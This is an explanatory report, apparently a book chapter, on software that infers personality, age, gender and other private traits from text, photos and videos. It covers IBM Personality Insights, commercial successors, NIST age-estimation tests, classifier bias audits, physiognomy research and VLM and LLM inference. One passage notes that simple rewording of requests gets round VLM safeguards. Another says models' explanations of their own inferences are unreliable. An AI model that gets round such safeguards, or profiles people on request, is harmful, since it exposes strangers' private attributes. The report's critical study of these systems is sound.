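A raw score is the model's direct output, from 0 to 1. A percentile compares that score with the scores of a sample population. For example, IBM says in its technical reference that an openness percentile of 0.60 means the writer is more open than 59% of the population.

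A raw score and a percentile can look very different. Suppose someone has a raw score of 0.6 for both openness and neuroticism. The Twitter users in IBM's 2017 study had average questionnaire scores of 0.76 for openness and 0.44 for neuroticism, after Arnoux and colleagues converted them to the same scale. If those scores followed a bell curve, 0.6 would be around the 9th percentile for openness and the 80th for neuroticism. Raw scores are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the range of other people's scores, which IBM warned might be much smaller than 0 to 1.

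The amount of text IBM asked for changed over time. *Incorporating Emotion and Personality-Based Analysis in User-Centered Modelling* (2016) gives a usual minimum of 3,000 words. Later, the service gave a warning for texts under 600 words and recommended 1,200 or more. It rejected texts under 100 words, as van Mil, Rastogi and Zaidman (2021) note in *Promises and Perils of Inferring Personality on GitHub*. Accuracy levelled off at about 3,000 words.

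IBM stated that the service kept neither the texts nor the profiles. IBM's servers still had to process the text, and this policy did not prevent customers from keeping the profiles.

### IBM's own test

To train and test the method, Arnoux and colleagues advertised a personality test on Twitter. People who took it answered the 50 IPIP statements, shared their tweets and then saw their scores. The team used data from the 1,323 people who had written at least 200 tweets, not counting retweets. Of these, 70% were under 25 and 52% were women.

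The researchers repeatedly trained the models on nine tenths of these people and tested them on the rest. They also rebuilt two earlier methods on the same tweets. Both used ridge regression, one with LIWC and the other with single words and phrases of two or three words, as in the Facebook study by Schwartz and colleagues.

| Correlation with self-report | LIWC | Words and phrases | IBM's method |
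|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Extraversion | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Agreeableness | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Neuroticism | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

Both parts of IBM's method, GloVe and Gaussian processes, seem to have helped. Combining GloVe with ridge regression, or LIWC with Gaussian processes, gave an average of about 0.26. GloVe also covered 92% of the words in the tweets, compared with 62% for LIWC.

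The comparison with the Facebook study shows only that IBM had found a better way to learn from a small group. The original study had tens of thousands of volunteers, and its five correlations averaged about 0.35, slightly above IBM's result. The rebuilt version learned from 1,323 people, too few for an open-vocabulary approach, and could use only the 2,000 most frequent words and phrases of each length.

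The study's title comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers trained the models on all the tweets but tested them on random samples of between 10 and 200 tweets per person. With 25 tweets, IBM's method did about as well as the best earlier method did with 200. By the researchers' conversion, 25 tweets are about 375 words, so a customer who submitted only that much text would have received the service's warning about too little text.

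Arnoux and colleagues also recruited 55 people with an average of 28 tweets each, which is closer to ordinary use. Their method's average error was 25% smaller than the word-and-phrase method's and 11% smaller than LIWC's. They report only errors for this group, not correlations, and a method can lower its error by guessing near the middle for everyone.

The researchers call their accuracy "moderate" and note that they tested only English tweets. They also tested only the five broad traits, so the study provides no evidence for the 30 facets, twelve needs or five values. IBM repeated the average correlation of 0.33 in its documentation and added a mean absolute error of 0.12. Readers can infer little about any one person from that error, even though it sounds small, as a later section explains.

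### A test on video interviews

Hickman and colleagues wanted to know whether the service would work in job interviews. They paid 180 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, $2 each to record a two- to four-minute video. Participants could talk about a personal experience, their dreams or an issue they felt strongly about. They also completed a 60-statement personality questionnaire.

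Software transcribed the speech, and the service returned scores for 166 of the transcripts. Three doctoral students watched the videos and rated each person's personality, which gave the researchers a second measure to compare with the service's scores.

| Trait | Service and self-report | Service and observers | Observers and self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
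| Extraversion | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Agreeableness | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Neuroticism | −0.20 | −0.41 | 0.31 |

The correlations between the service's scores and self-reports average only 0.05, because one is negative and cancels out much of the rest. For openness and agreeableness, the service did slightly better than the students, but both did badly.

Its scores also varied very little between people. Their standard deviation, which measures spread around the average, was only a fifth to a quarter of that of the self-reports. This is typical of a model that has little useful information and so predicts scores near the average. The problem is hard to see in percentiles, because a tiny difference in raw scores can become a large difference in rank.

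The neuroticism scores were the strangest result, because people whom the service rated as more neurotic tended to rate themselves as less neurotic, and the students agreed with them. The service's neuroticism scores also rose with its scores for conscientiousness (correlation 0.70) and extraversion (0.54), whereas neurotic people usually score lower on both in questionnaires. It rated men as more neurotic than women, although the women's self-ratings were higher than the men's.

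All of these results would make sense if the scale were reversed. IBM called neuroticism "emotional range", so Hickman and colleagues repeatedly checked the documentation in case they had misread it, but a high score was supposed to mean more stress, anger or depression. When they asked IBM how the five traits correlated in its own tests, IBM refused to share the figures, but acknowledged that neuroticism scores sometimes didn't fit with the others and said it planned to correct this in an update.

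### Was the interview test fair?

The main objection, which Hickman and colleagues raise themselves, is that the texts were short, but length can explain only part of the result. The average video lasted 3 minutes and 10 seconds, or about 475 words at an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, which is below IBM's minimum of 600. But the researchers give the service's average correlation as 0.21 for 600 words and 0.26 for 3,000, so a text slightly under the minimum shouldn't lower it to 0.05.

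The texts were also unlike the tweets that IBM had used for training, because people talk differently from how they tweet and the transcription software must have made mistakes. IBM advertised the service for emails, text messages, tweets and forum posts, but not for speech. The videos may also have contained little information about personality, since even the students, who could see faces and hear voices, reached an average correlation of only 0.17 with the self-reports.

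Too little text, or the wrong kind, should push a correlation towards zero, not reverse it. The correlation of −0.41 for neuroticism, across 166 people, is also very unlikely to be chance, so it probably reflects a fault in the service, at least for this kind of text.

Van Mil and colleagues ran the service on comments from GitHub, a site where programmers work on software together, and compared its scores with questionnaires from 267 of the developers. They also tested two older models based on LIWC. After the researchers put the scores on the same scale, all three did about equally well, so IBM's embeddings had no clear advantage over word lists here.

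The errors were large, reaching 0.34 for openness and 0.54 for agreeableness at the 95% level, on a scale from 0 to 1. A person the service rated as very agreeable could be disagreeable. The researchers had stretched the scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1, which exaggerates errors when a model's predictions are bunched together. Comments about code are also unusual texts, and removing the code itself reduced some errors by up to 36%. Even so, van Mil and colleagues warn strongly against using such scores for decisions about individuals.

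Neither study used tweets, so neither contradicts IBM's figure of 0.33 for Twitter users, but customers couldn't count on the same accuracy elsewhere.

### What customers did with the profiles

Marketing was a major use of Personality Insights. Audiense, a company that sells reports on social media audiences, included the traits, needs and values in its product. Its *How is the Personality tab calculated?* suggests using them to find a tone of voice that an audience will respond to, for example in an advertisement. Audiense also used IBM's consumption preferences to estimate what share of an audience was likely to respond to targeted advertising, according to its *Buying Mindset Tab of Insights Reports*.

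Weak predictions are more useful when averaged over an audience, because random errors partly cancel out. But the people with profiles may not be typical of the audience. In an example from Audiense's *Personality Insights*, only 29 of 99 users had tweeted enough words to get a profile.

Other customers worked in finance and higher education, according to Hickman and colleagues, and some researchers used the scores to look for cyberbullies on Twitter. Developers could also try an application that matched people with celebrities by comparing their tweets, according to *Watson Personality Insights*, a page of links for developers.

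### Why IBM closed it

IBM began to withdraw Personality Insights on 1 December 2020, when it stopped customers from setting up new instances, according to *性格分析APIの「Personality Insights」が提供終了になるので代替APIを探してみた* (2021), a Japanese developer's article based on IBM Japan's announcement. Existing customers could use the service until IBM closed it on 1 December 2021. IBM recommended Watson Natural Language Understanding instead in its withdrawal notice in *Class PersonalityInsightsV3*. That service finds keywords, emotions and other features of a text, but doesn't produce a personality profile.

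In *Watson PI Deprecated*, Jones (2020) asked on IBM's customer forum for more information about the service's withdrawal. Sean Sodha replied for the company that IBM was closing the service because it had been "frozen" for several years. He didn't mention accuracy or privacy. The freeze makes it unclear whether IBM ever made the correction it had promised Hickman and colleagues, and the withdrawal notice still gave 13 October 2017 as the date of the current version.

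Some customers were unprepared. One wrote in the same discussion that they had heard the news from a friend and that nobody at IBM had known about it. The customer had since found other services and recommended one, Humantic AI.

### What similar services offer in 2026

Humantic AI sells personality predictions to sales and recruiting teams. Customers can submit a text, a CV, an email address or a link to a LinkedIn profile. They get Big Five scores, advice on how to communicate with the person, and scores from DISC, an older model with four traits: dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. According to Humantic AI's *Buyer Intelligence*, the company now offers its profiles inside ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, so a salesperson can ask a chatbot about a potential buyer.

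Humantic AI presents itself as IBM's successor and claims much higher accuracy. It cites a study of 120 people by the psychologist Tom Janz, in which its predictions had an average correlation of 0.71 with observed behaviour, compared with 0.35 for IBM. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because IBM's is based on self-reports of the Big Five, while Humantic AI's is based on observed behaviour and 16 different factors, in different people. A correlation of 0.71 would also be far above the limit that Novikov and colleagues consider credible for self-reports, so it would need strong independent confirmation.

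Humantic AI also gives its accuracy as "between 80-100%". For a trait measured on a continuous scale, such a percentage is meaningless without a definition of how close a prediction must be to count as correct. In a table comparing itself with IBM, Humantic AI acknowledges that it hasn't completed validation studies for some of the languages it supports.

Its competitor Crystal offers DISC profiles, also mainly to sales teams. Crystal's *The State of the Buyer Report 2026* (2026) surveyed 215 business buyers about which sales behaviour they trust and how different DISC types buy. It doesn't test whether Crystal's software assigns people the right type. Crystal has advertised an accuracy of 80%, based partly on users' ratings of their profiles. Such ratings are weak evidence because people readily accept vague or flattering descriptions of themselves.

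Symanto, a text analysis company, markets its Big Five service as a replacement for IBM's. Its *An Alternative to IBM Watson AI Personality Insights* recommends at least 3,500 words per person, more than IBM did. For shorter texts, Symanto sells a different product, which it says works on a single tweet. That product describes how someone is communicating at the moment, for example whether they are asking for advice.

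In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022), Rhea, Markey and colleagues from New York University and elsewhere tested Humantic AI and Crystal without the companies' cooperation. They found that neither company explained how it had arrived at its accuracy figures. The researchers couldn't check the predictions against people's true personalities, so they tested whether each service gave consistent scores for the same person. They collected CVs, LinkedIn profiles and Twitter accounts from 94 graduate students and submitted them between November 2020 and September 2021. For decisions about individuals, they required a correlation of at least 0.90 between two sets of scores for the same people.

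Both services failed to produce consistent scores from people's CVs and LinkedIn profiles. Crystal's correlations between the two ranged from 0.23 to 0.53. For the 27 students whose CVs didn't mention LinkedIn, Humantic AI's ranged from −0.31 to 0.30, so its scores from the two sources were almost unrelated. Crystal's scores also depended on the file format. Two people had steadiness scores of about 30 when the researchers submitted their CVs as plain text and about 60 when they used PDFs, while for two others the PDF score was about half the plain-text score.

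Humantic AI gave consistent scores across file formats, with correlations above 0.98. But if a CV contained a LinkedIn link and an email address, the service connected the two and returned the same personality whenever that address appeared again, even in an otherwise blank document. In one case, it connected a student's LinkedIn profile with the email address of someone the student had listed as a reference. The opt-out form didn't appear to work.

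Both companies may have improved their software since 2021. Giving consistent scores is only a minimum requirement, since a service could give the same wrong answer every time. But employers could already buy these scores and use them to rank applicants. A later section covers the harms of this use.

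## What can be inferred from a photo?

The night-shift worker's profile picture shows one adult in a woollen hat on the deck of a ferry. Features of the face, such as wrinkles and the shape of the jaw, can be informative. So can the worker's choices about whether to appear alone, wear a hat, smile or use a filter, and which photo to post. Details in the surroundings can also help, such as a name on a lifebelt that could narrow down where the worker lives or travels.

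Programs that estimate age and gender work mostly from the face. Several studies have tried to infer personality from the face too, but it is hard to tell whether their programs respond to faces or to how people present themselves. Vision-language models (VLMs), language models that also take images as input, can also use the surroundings, and can sometimes infer a person's traits from a picture with nobody in it.

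### From pixels to an age

A program first searches the image for areas that look like a face and draws a box around each. It then locates landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and rotates and resizes the picture so that the eyes are always in the same place. Without this step, tilting the head would change all the numbers the program computes next.

VirtualIdentity uses landmark positions, which describe the shape of a face but omit skin details such as wrinkles and grey stubble. Most newer programs use a convolutional neural network, which computes its own features from the pixels.

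The network slides a small grid of weights across the picture. At each position, it multiplies the brightness of each pixel by the matching weight and adds up the results. Suppose the weights for three neighbouring pixels are −1, 0 and 1. On smooth skin, where all three brightness values are 100, the sum is 0. At the edge of a wrinkle, where the values are 60, 80 and 100, the sum is 40, so a large sum marks an edge. Later layers do the same to the results of earlier ones, so they can detect combinations of edges, such as the fan of lines beside an eye. The final result is a list of numbers that represents the whole face, much as an embedding represents a text. Training adjusts the weights in the grids too, so nobody has to design a grid to detect wrinkles.

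The last step turns this list into an answer. For gender, the network usually computes a probability and picks the likelier label. For age, it can use regression, or it can assign a probability to every age from 0 to 100 and take the average, as Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool proposed in *DEX* (2015):

estimated age = Σ (age × probability of that age)

If the network gives age 28 a probability of 0.3, 31 a probability of 0.5 and 36 a probability of 0.2, the estimate is the weighted average, 8.4 + 15.5 + 7.2 = 31.1. This average can mislead when the probability is split between distant ages. If the network gives 20 and 40 a probability of 0.5 each, the estimate is 30, even though the network gave that age a probability of zero. The same three researchers assembled the IMDB faces that VirtualIdentity used.

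None of this requires knowing the person's name. Facial age estimation software, for example, predicts a person's age without identifying them, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining facial age estimation*.

### How close the age estimates are

The best public figures come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests companies' algorithms on photos the companies have never had access to. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) began with six algorithms and about eleven million photos from government files, and by the August 2025 update it covered 33 algorithms. The table gives the mean absolute error, in years, of five of them for people aged 18 to 24.

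| Algorithm | Mugshots | Immigration office photos | Visa photos | Border webcam photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula 000 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Innovatrics 001 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Yoti 003 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Jumio 000 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Inbut 000 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 3.2 |

These errors are small, but the age range is also narrow. If ages were spread evenly from 18 to 24, always guessing 21 would give an average error of only 1.7 years, lower than any in the table. The comparison is unfair to the algorithms, because they weren't given the information that everyone was under 25. Regula's results for older people are more impressive. For ages 51 to 80, its average error on the immigration office photos was 3.2 years for both women and men, whereas always guessing the middle of that range would give an average error of about seven years. Other algorithms did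 much worse with this age group, including Youverse, whose average errors were 12.3 years for women and 9.7 for men.

Photo quality matters a great deal. Officers take the border photos with a webcam, often at an angle and in poor light. The eyes in these photos are 38 pixels apart on average, compared with 69 in the visa photos, according to NIST. Even so, some algorithms did better on the border photos, so each seems to have its own weaknesses. Glasses also increased the errors of four of the first six algorithms.

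Social media photos can be worse than any of these. People pout, retouch their skin, wear sunglasses or upload a picture that is five years old. The evaluation left out make-up, disguises and attempts to fool the software, so its figures probably overstate how accurate an algorithm would be on a stranger's profile picture.

Age estimation has improved, though unevenly. According to NIST, the best algorithm in 2014 had an average error of 4.3 years on visa photos. On 6.2 million such photos, the best algorithm in the 2025 update had an average error 1.68 years lower. Nine of the 33 algorithms in the update were still less accurate than the best one from 2014.

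An average also doesn't show how often an estimate is far off. On the immigration office photos, Regula's algorithm judged 2.4% of 17-year-olds to be 25 or older, and Yoti's newest algorithm judged 6.7% to be. Such errors matter for platforms' age checks. The error rates also differ by region of birth, which NIST used as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. The table shows how often three algorithms judged 17-year-olds to be 25 or older, by region.

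| Algorithm | Girls, East Africa | Boys, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Boys, East Asia | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula 000 | 7% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 2% | 0% |
| Innovatrics 001 | 17% | 2% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 2% | 0% |
| Yoti 003 | 11% | 1.2% | 12% | 2% | 5% | 0.6% |

Some of these percentages are based on few photos and have margins of error of several percentage points, but the gap between girls and boys appears in nearly every algorithm. Innovatrics had one of the lowest average errors, yet it overestimated the ages of 17-year-old East African girls by eight years about one time in six.

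Companies have been working on these gaps. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* describes a February 2026 entry from the company ROC with average errors of 2.5 years for South Asian women, 2.9 for West African women and 2.5 for West African men, all the lowest so far. In May, Innovatrics brought its average error for East African men and women below 3.5 years, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. But there is still no single best algorithm, because the rankings change with the ages, groups and image resolution that a buyer cares about, according to *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (Singal, 2026).

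### Gender from a face

Gender classifiers can be accurate overall but much less accurate for some groups. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software on photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Microsoft's classifier was wrong 6.3% of the time overall, but about one time in five for women with darker skin. The other two companies' classifiers were wrong about one time in three for these women.

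A year later, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Errors for lighter-skinned men, 2018 | Errors for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Errors for darker-skinned women, repeat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

All three had released new versions. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies missing from the first audit, Amazon and Kairos, whose error rates for darker-skinned women were 31.4% and 22.5%. The contrast suggests that companies could have fixed much of the problem earlier, and that being named in public gave them a reason to fix it.

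In *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Os Keyes reviewed research on automatic gender recognition and objected that almost all of it treated gender as having two values, and most treated it as fixed and visible in the body. But gender identity is a person's own sense of who they are, which a camera doesn't record. A classifier can only measure how closely a face resembles faces that somebody labelled "male" or "female", and better training data can't change that.

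For *How Computers See Gender* (2019), Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, Jacob Paul and Jed Brubaker ran commercial gender classifiers on 2,450 Instagram photos from people who had described their gender in a hashtag. On average, the classifiers were right for about 98% of the people who used the hashtags for women and men, 87% of trans women and 71% of trans men. Because the classifiers had only two labels, they were wrong about everyone who was non-binary, agender or genderqueer.

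A developer could answer Keyes by claiming to estimate only *perceived* gender, as the LAION annotation project does. This description is more honest, and perceived gender may be enough for counting how often women appear in news photos. But it doesn't justify using the estimate to decide how to address someone or which changing room they may enter. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw age and gender estimates from its face analysis service.

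### The pictures people choose

People choose their profile pictures, as they choose the words in a post, so the pictures might reveal something about personality even if faces don't. Leqi Liu, Daniel Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues examined this in *Analyzing Personality through Social Media Profile Picture Choice* (2016), using the pictures of more than 66,000 Twitter users. They measured features such as colour, composition and facial expression, and adjusted for age and gender. Agreeable and conscientious people showed more positive emotion in their pictures. People high in openness chose photos that scored better on measures of aesthetic quality.

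The ground truth is weak because software had estimated most of these users' traits from their tweets. Gjurković left labels of this kind out of PANDORA. If the picture model's predictions correlated at 0.2 with the text estimates, and the text estimates correlated at 0.35 with self-reports, the predictions would correlate with the self-reports at only 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07, assuming nothing else connected pictures to personality. The large number of users doesn't solve this problem, and it makes even tiny effects statistically significant. With 66,000 people, a correlation of 0.01 passes the usual test.

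*What your Facebook Profile Picture Reveals about your Personality* (2017), by Cristina Segalin, Fabio Celli and colleagues, used the profile pictures of nearly 12,000 users of the myPersonality app who had filled in a personality questionnaire. Extraverted and agreeable people tended to have warm colours and several faces in their pictures, and neurotic people were more often indoors. A program and human raters then sorted people into high and low scorers on each trait. The program did better than the averaged human ratings for extraversion and neuroticism, but not clearly better for the other three traits. Because people were sorted into two groups, the results don't translate directly into the correlations that other studies report.

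The results of both studies can be explained without a theory about bones or genes. For example, someone who likes company has more group photos to choose from. People can therefore change their estimated personality by changing their picture, for instance by replacing a photo of a party with one of an empty beach.

### Can a program read personality from the face?

In *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* (2020), Alexander Kachur, Evgeny Osin and colleagues trained neural networks to predict Big Five personality scores from photos of faces. They used 31,367 photos from 12,447 volunteers who had completed a Big Five questionnaire. The correlation between predicted and questionnaire scores averaged 0.243. It was highest for conscientiousness, at 0.360 for men and 0.335 for women.

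An average correlation of 0.243 is about what LIWC's word categories achieve together. If the scores follow a bell curve, the program would pick the higher scorer of two random people about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The correlation also doesn't show what the networks detected. Some personality traits vary with age and gender, which software can infer quite well from a face. In an invented example, half of a group are 20-year-olds who average 3.5 for conscientiousness and half are 50-year-olds who average 3.7, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in each half. A program that recognised only the age group would reach a correlation of 0.16 without detecting anything about personality. Kachur and colleagues reported results for men and women separately, so differences between the sexes can't explain their result. But the volunteers supplied their own photos, and a conscientious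 person may well use a sharper picture, comb their hair or look straight at the camera. The researchers left it to future studies to separate the shape of the face from the image's other characteristics.

In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), Marius Guenzel, Shimon Kogan, Marina Niessner and Kelly Shue applied the method to the LinkedIn photos of 96,000 MBA graduates to estimate their Big Five traits. These estimates, which they call the "Photo Big 5", predicted the graduates' business school rank, pay, seniority and promotions. The estimates correlated only modestly with grades and test scores, and improved predictions of career outcomes about as much as those did.

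This result doesn't show whether the personality scores are right, which would require comparing them with the graduates' own questionnaire answers. The researchers adjusted for characteristics such as race, age and attractiveness, but a LinkedIn photo may also reflect the price of the photographer, the cut of a suit and how much someone knows about what recruiters like. If employers promote people who look confident, a program that detects a confident look will predict promotions regardless of those people's actual personalities.

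### The dispute over physiognomy

Physiognomy is the old belief that a person's face reveals their character. In the nineteenth century, the Italian doctor Cesare Lombroso claimed he could recognise born criminals by features such as their jaws and ears. In *Physiognomy's New Clothes* (2017), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov argued that neural networks were giving this belief a new scientific appearance.

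For *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images* (2016), Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained classifiers on the ID photos of 1,856 Chinese men, nearly half of them convicted criminals. The best classifier separated the two groups with almost 90% accuracy. Critics have pointed out that in the published examples the criminals seem to be frowning and the others faintly smiling, so the program may have learned to detect an expression. The labels were also a problem, because a conviction records what a court decided. If courts are harsher on men who look threatening, the program learns the courts' prejudice, and its results can be mistaken for facts about the men.

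Wu and Zhang replied that they had never proposed using the program in law enforcement, which is a fair point. They also said they had excluded photos with obvious expressions, but not faint ones. In saying so they conceded most of the objection, because the critics had noticed a faint smile.

Personality researchers have a better defence, since they use people's own answers as labels and report much smaller effects. Kachur and colleagues also suggest why faces and personality might be linked. Genes and hormones may influence both, and people may grow into the character that others expect from their looks. For example, a child with a friendly face might be treated more kindly and become more trusting. These explanations are possible, but a correlation in volunteers' photos could also come from grooming, such as a tidy haircut. Guenzel and colleagues acknowledge another part of the criticism,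 warning that using their estimates in hiring could lead to discrimination and threaten people's autonomy.

Two studies of other characteristics come closer to testing the alternatives. One follows up a 2018 paper by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who reported that a program could distinguish gay from straight people by their dating-site photos, an inference that EU law now restricts. John Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, repeated the work with 20,910 new photos and got accuracies of 68% for men and 77% for women. When he blurred the faces heavily, removing the detailed shape of features such as the nose and jaw but leaving overall colour and brightness, accuracy fell only to 63% and 72%. Much of the signal could therefore come from lighting, skin tone or the style of photo. Changing make-up, glasses or facial hair made little difference to the predictions, which counts against the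 simplest explanations based on grooming.

In a 2024 study of political orientation, Kosinski, Poruz Khambatta and Wang removed self-presentation as far as they could by photographing 591 people in a laboratory with neutral expressions and the same head position, lighting and type of clothing. After the researchers adjusted for age, gender and ethnicity, an algorithm's predictions still correlated at 0.22 with people's answers to a political questionnaire, and human raters' predictions correlated at 0.21.

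This is the best evidence that something in the face itself can carry a weak signal. Conservatives tended to have larger lower faces, but that might reflect weight or way of life as easily as anything inborn, so the result doesn't vindicate Lombroso. Political orientation also isn't one of the Big Five. Repeating the procedure with a personality questionnaire would be a much better test than another study of a hundred thousand LinkedIn photos.

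### What a VLM can do with the background

Older programs need a face, or at least a trained list of image features, but a VLM can combine the contents of a picture with general knowledge. From the ferry photo, it might read the shipping company's name, connect it with a route, and suggest that the worker lives near one of two ports.

Batuhan Tömekçe, Mark Vero and colleagues showed that this works even when the picture contains no useful view of a person. For *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (2024), they collected images that people had posted on Reddit and labelled the posters' characteristics by hand. They left out cases where a label came directly from someone's appearance, so the models had to work from things like furniture, documents and the view from a window. The best of seven VLMs was right 77.6% of the time, and models with greater general ability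 tended to do better. Safeguards didn't help much. Simple changes to the wording of the request could get around them, as Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026) note in *Which Private Attributes Do VLMs Agree On and Predict Well?*

The 77.6% figure applies to images in which a human annotator had found enough evidence to assign a label. Most holiday photos and pictures of meals contain less evidence, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a model would succeed on a random photo.

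VLMs also report human characteristics where there are none. Hrynenko and colleagues gave three small open models 8,000 photos and asked whether each of 67 private attributes was visible, but not what its value was. They then checked by hand 50 cases in which all three models reported that gender was visible and the original human annotator had disagreed. The models were right in only 18% of them, and most of the errors involved statues, drawings and dolls. For age group, the models were right in 64% of such cases, because the annotators had often overlooked someone. A program that builds profiles from whole photo albums could easily mistake a statue's apparent age for that of the album's owner.

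### From one picture to many

A video contains many pictures, as well as movement and a sequence of events. In *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 508 everyday videos that 58 people in China had already published. They asked vision-language models (VLMs) to infer seven facts about each video's creator, with "unknown" as an allowed answer. Sixty people tried the same task on ten videos each.

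Zhang and colleagues conclude that VLMs have superhuman abilities here, but their accuracy figures leave out the videos for which a model answered "unknown". The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models, which received 15 frames from each video. The last column counts "unknown" as a wrong answer by multiplying the model's accuracy by the share of videos for which it did not answer "unknown".

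| | Humans, accuracy | Gemini, accuracy when it gave an answer | Gemini, "unknown" | Gemini, right answers as a share of all videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 67% | 78% | 43% | 44% |
| Age bracket | 56% | 73% | 34% | 48% |
| Income bracket | 23% | 58% | 71% | 17% |
| Occupation | 30% | 68% | 57% | 29% |

The humans always gave an answer for these four attributes, so their percentages cover all the videos. Across all the videos, they were right more often than Gemini on gender, age and income, and about as often on occupation. The videos for which Gemini gave an answer may also have been the easier ones, where people would have done better too.

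The model can still do harm. Someone looking for a few wealthy targets among a million accounts doesn't need an answer for every account, and a program that gives no answer when the evidence is thin is more useful for this purpose than one that always guesses. The occupation result is especially notable because there were 22 options.

Movement seems to help models infer age. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, got the age bracket right 54% of the time from full videos and 47% from single images. Zhang and colleagues also shuffled the frames to test whether the order of events matters. The model's accuracy for marital status fell from 72% to 61%, which they take as a sign that it follows how people interact over time. But it answered "unknown" for marital status in about nine videos out of ten, so the drop was based on few cases and wasn't statistically significant.

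Some of the model's reasoning was simply stereotyping. In one video, the camera moves slowly over stone railings and reflections in water. The model inferred that the person filming was a woman, because it associated this style with female creators, and that she was single, because no companion appeared. In another, someone looks closely at the air conditioning in a shopping centre, and the model inferred that this person was a male engineer. Such guesses can raise average accuracy while systematically misjudging people who don't fit the stereotype, such as women who repair air conditioners.

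Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the models' explanations could be trusted. They asked a model which objects had led to its answer, hid those objects in the video and ran the inference again. For gender, the objects the model named tended to matter. For other attributes, the link was weak, and common objects such as mobile phones often made the answer worse even when the model had cited them as evidence. A model's explanation is therefore not a reliable guide to why it inferred, for example, that someone has a low income.

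Separate photos can be combined in a similar way. One might show a face and a school badge, another the same badge and a street sign, and a third the same street and a name on a letterbox. Together, they connect the face to a name and an address.

*MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 40 invented people, so that nobody's privacy is at risk. Each person has ten images and a written description, linked by details such as a face, a fingerprint, a name or an address. More than 50 VLMs had to decide, for example, whether two images belonged to the same person, or follow a chain of clues from a face to a place to an identity. Refusals counted as failures. Sun and colleagues found that 60% of widely used models could do this kind of linking. The best open model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, averaged 0.874 out of 1 across the linking tasks.

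Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open model, and no company can then refuse the request. But the test is easier than real life. The researchers made sure that each person's images contained consistent links, whereas a stranger's photos may have none, and someone first has to find the right ten images among billions. Newer models will probably do better than those tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

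Estimated age and gender reveal more when combined with other details. In *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026) sort what a photo can reveal into four levels. A recognisable face or a passport number is at the top because it identifies a person on its own. Age, gender, occupation and clues to location are on the third level because they identify nobody alone but may do so together. Their example is a hospital photo with a wristband, a room number and an unusual medical device, which could narrow the possible patients to a handful.

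Research on databases has found that a postcode, date of birth and gender are enough to single out 87% of people in the United States. A face alone doesn't reveal a date of birth, because even an age estimate accurate to within three years either way leaves more than 2,500 possible dates. Finding the exact date takes other clues, such as a birthday cake with a number on it and a date in the caption.

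## What can large language models infer about a writer?

The programs in the previous sections were trained on data from people whose traits were already recorded, such as students who had filled in a questionnaire or bloggers who had listed their age. Someone using an LLM doesn't have to collect such data and can simply write a prompt that contains a person's posts and a request such as "Estimate this person's age, gender and home town, and explain your reasoning".

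An LLM can infer a writer's traits because developers train it to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, and learning which topics tend to appear together improves its predictions. Someone who mentions a pension, for example, is more likely to bring up grandchildren than homework. A word-counting program needs labelled examples to learn that "pension" suggests an older writer, while an LLM has already learned the connection from its general training.

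The advantage is greatest for rare words, and one rare word can be a stronger clue than a hundred common ones. The 2013 Facebook study dropped every word that fewer than 1% of its volunteers had used, because a program can't learn much from a handful of people. An LLM's training data may contain the same word thousands of times.

### One remark about a commute

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about a nasty intersection on their way to work, where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". The comment doesn't name a city, but OpenAI's GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, which is known for the hook turn, an unusual manoeuvre in which a driver turns right from the left-hand lane. The commute also suggests that the writer lives there and isn't just visiting.

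The same invented person complains that a shop now charges more for "34d", probably a bra size, and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. The series first ran in 1990 and 1991, so someone who was 13 to 18 then would have been about 45 to 51 in 2023. Together, the three remarks suggest a woman in her late forties who lives in Melbourne.

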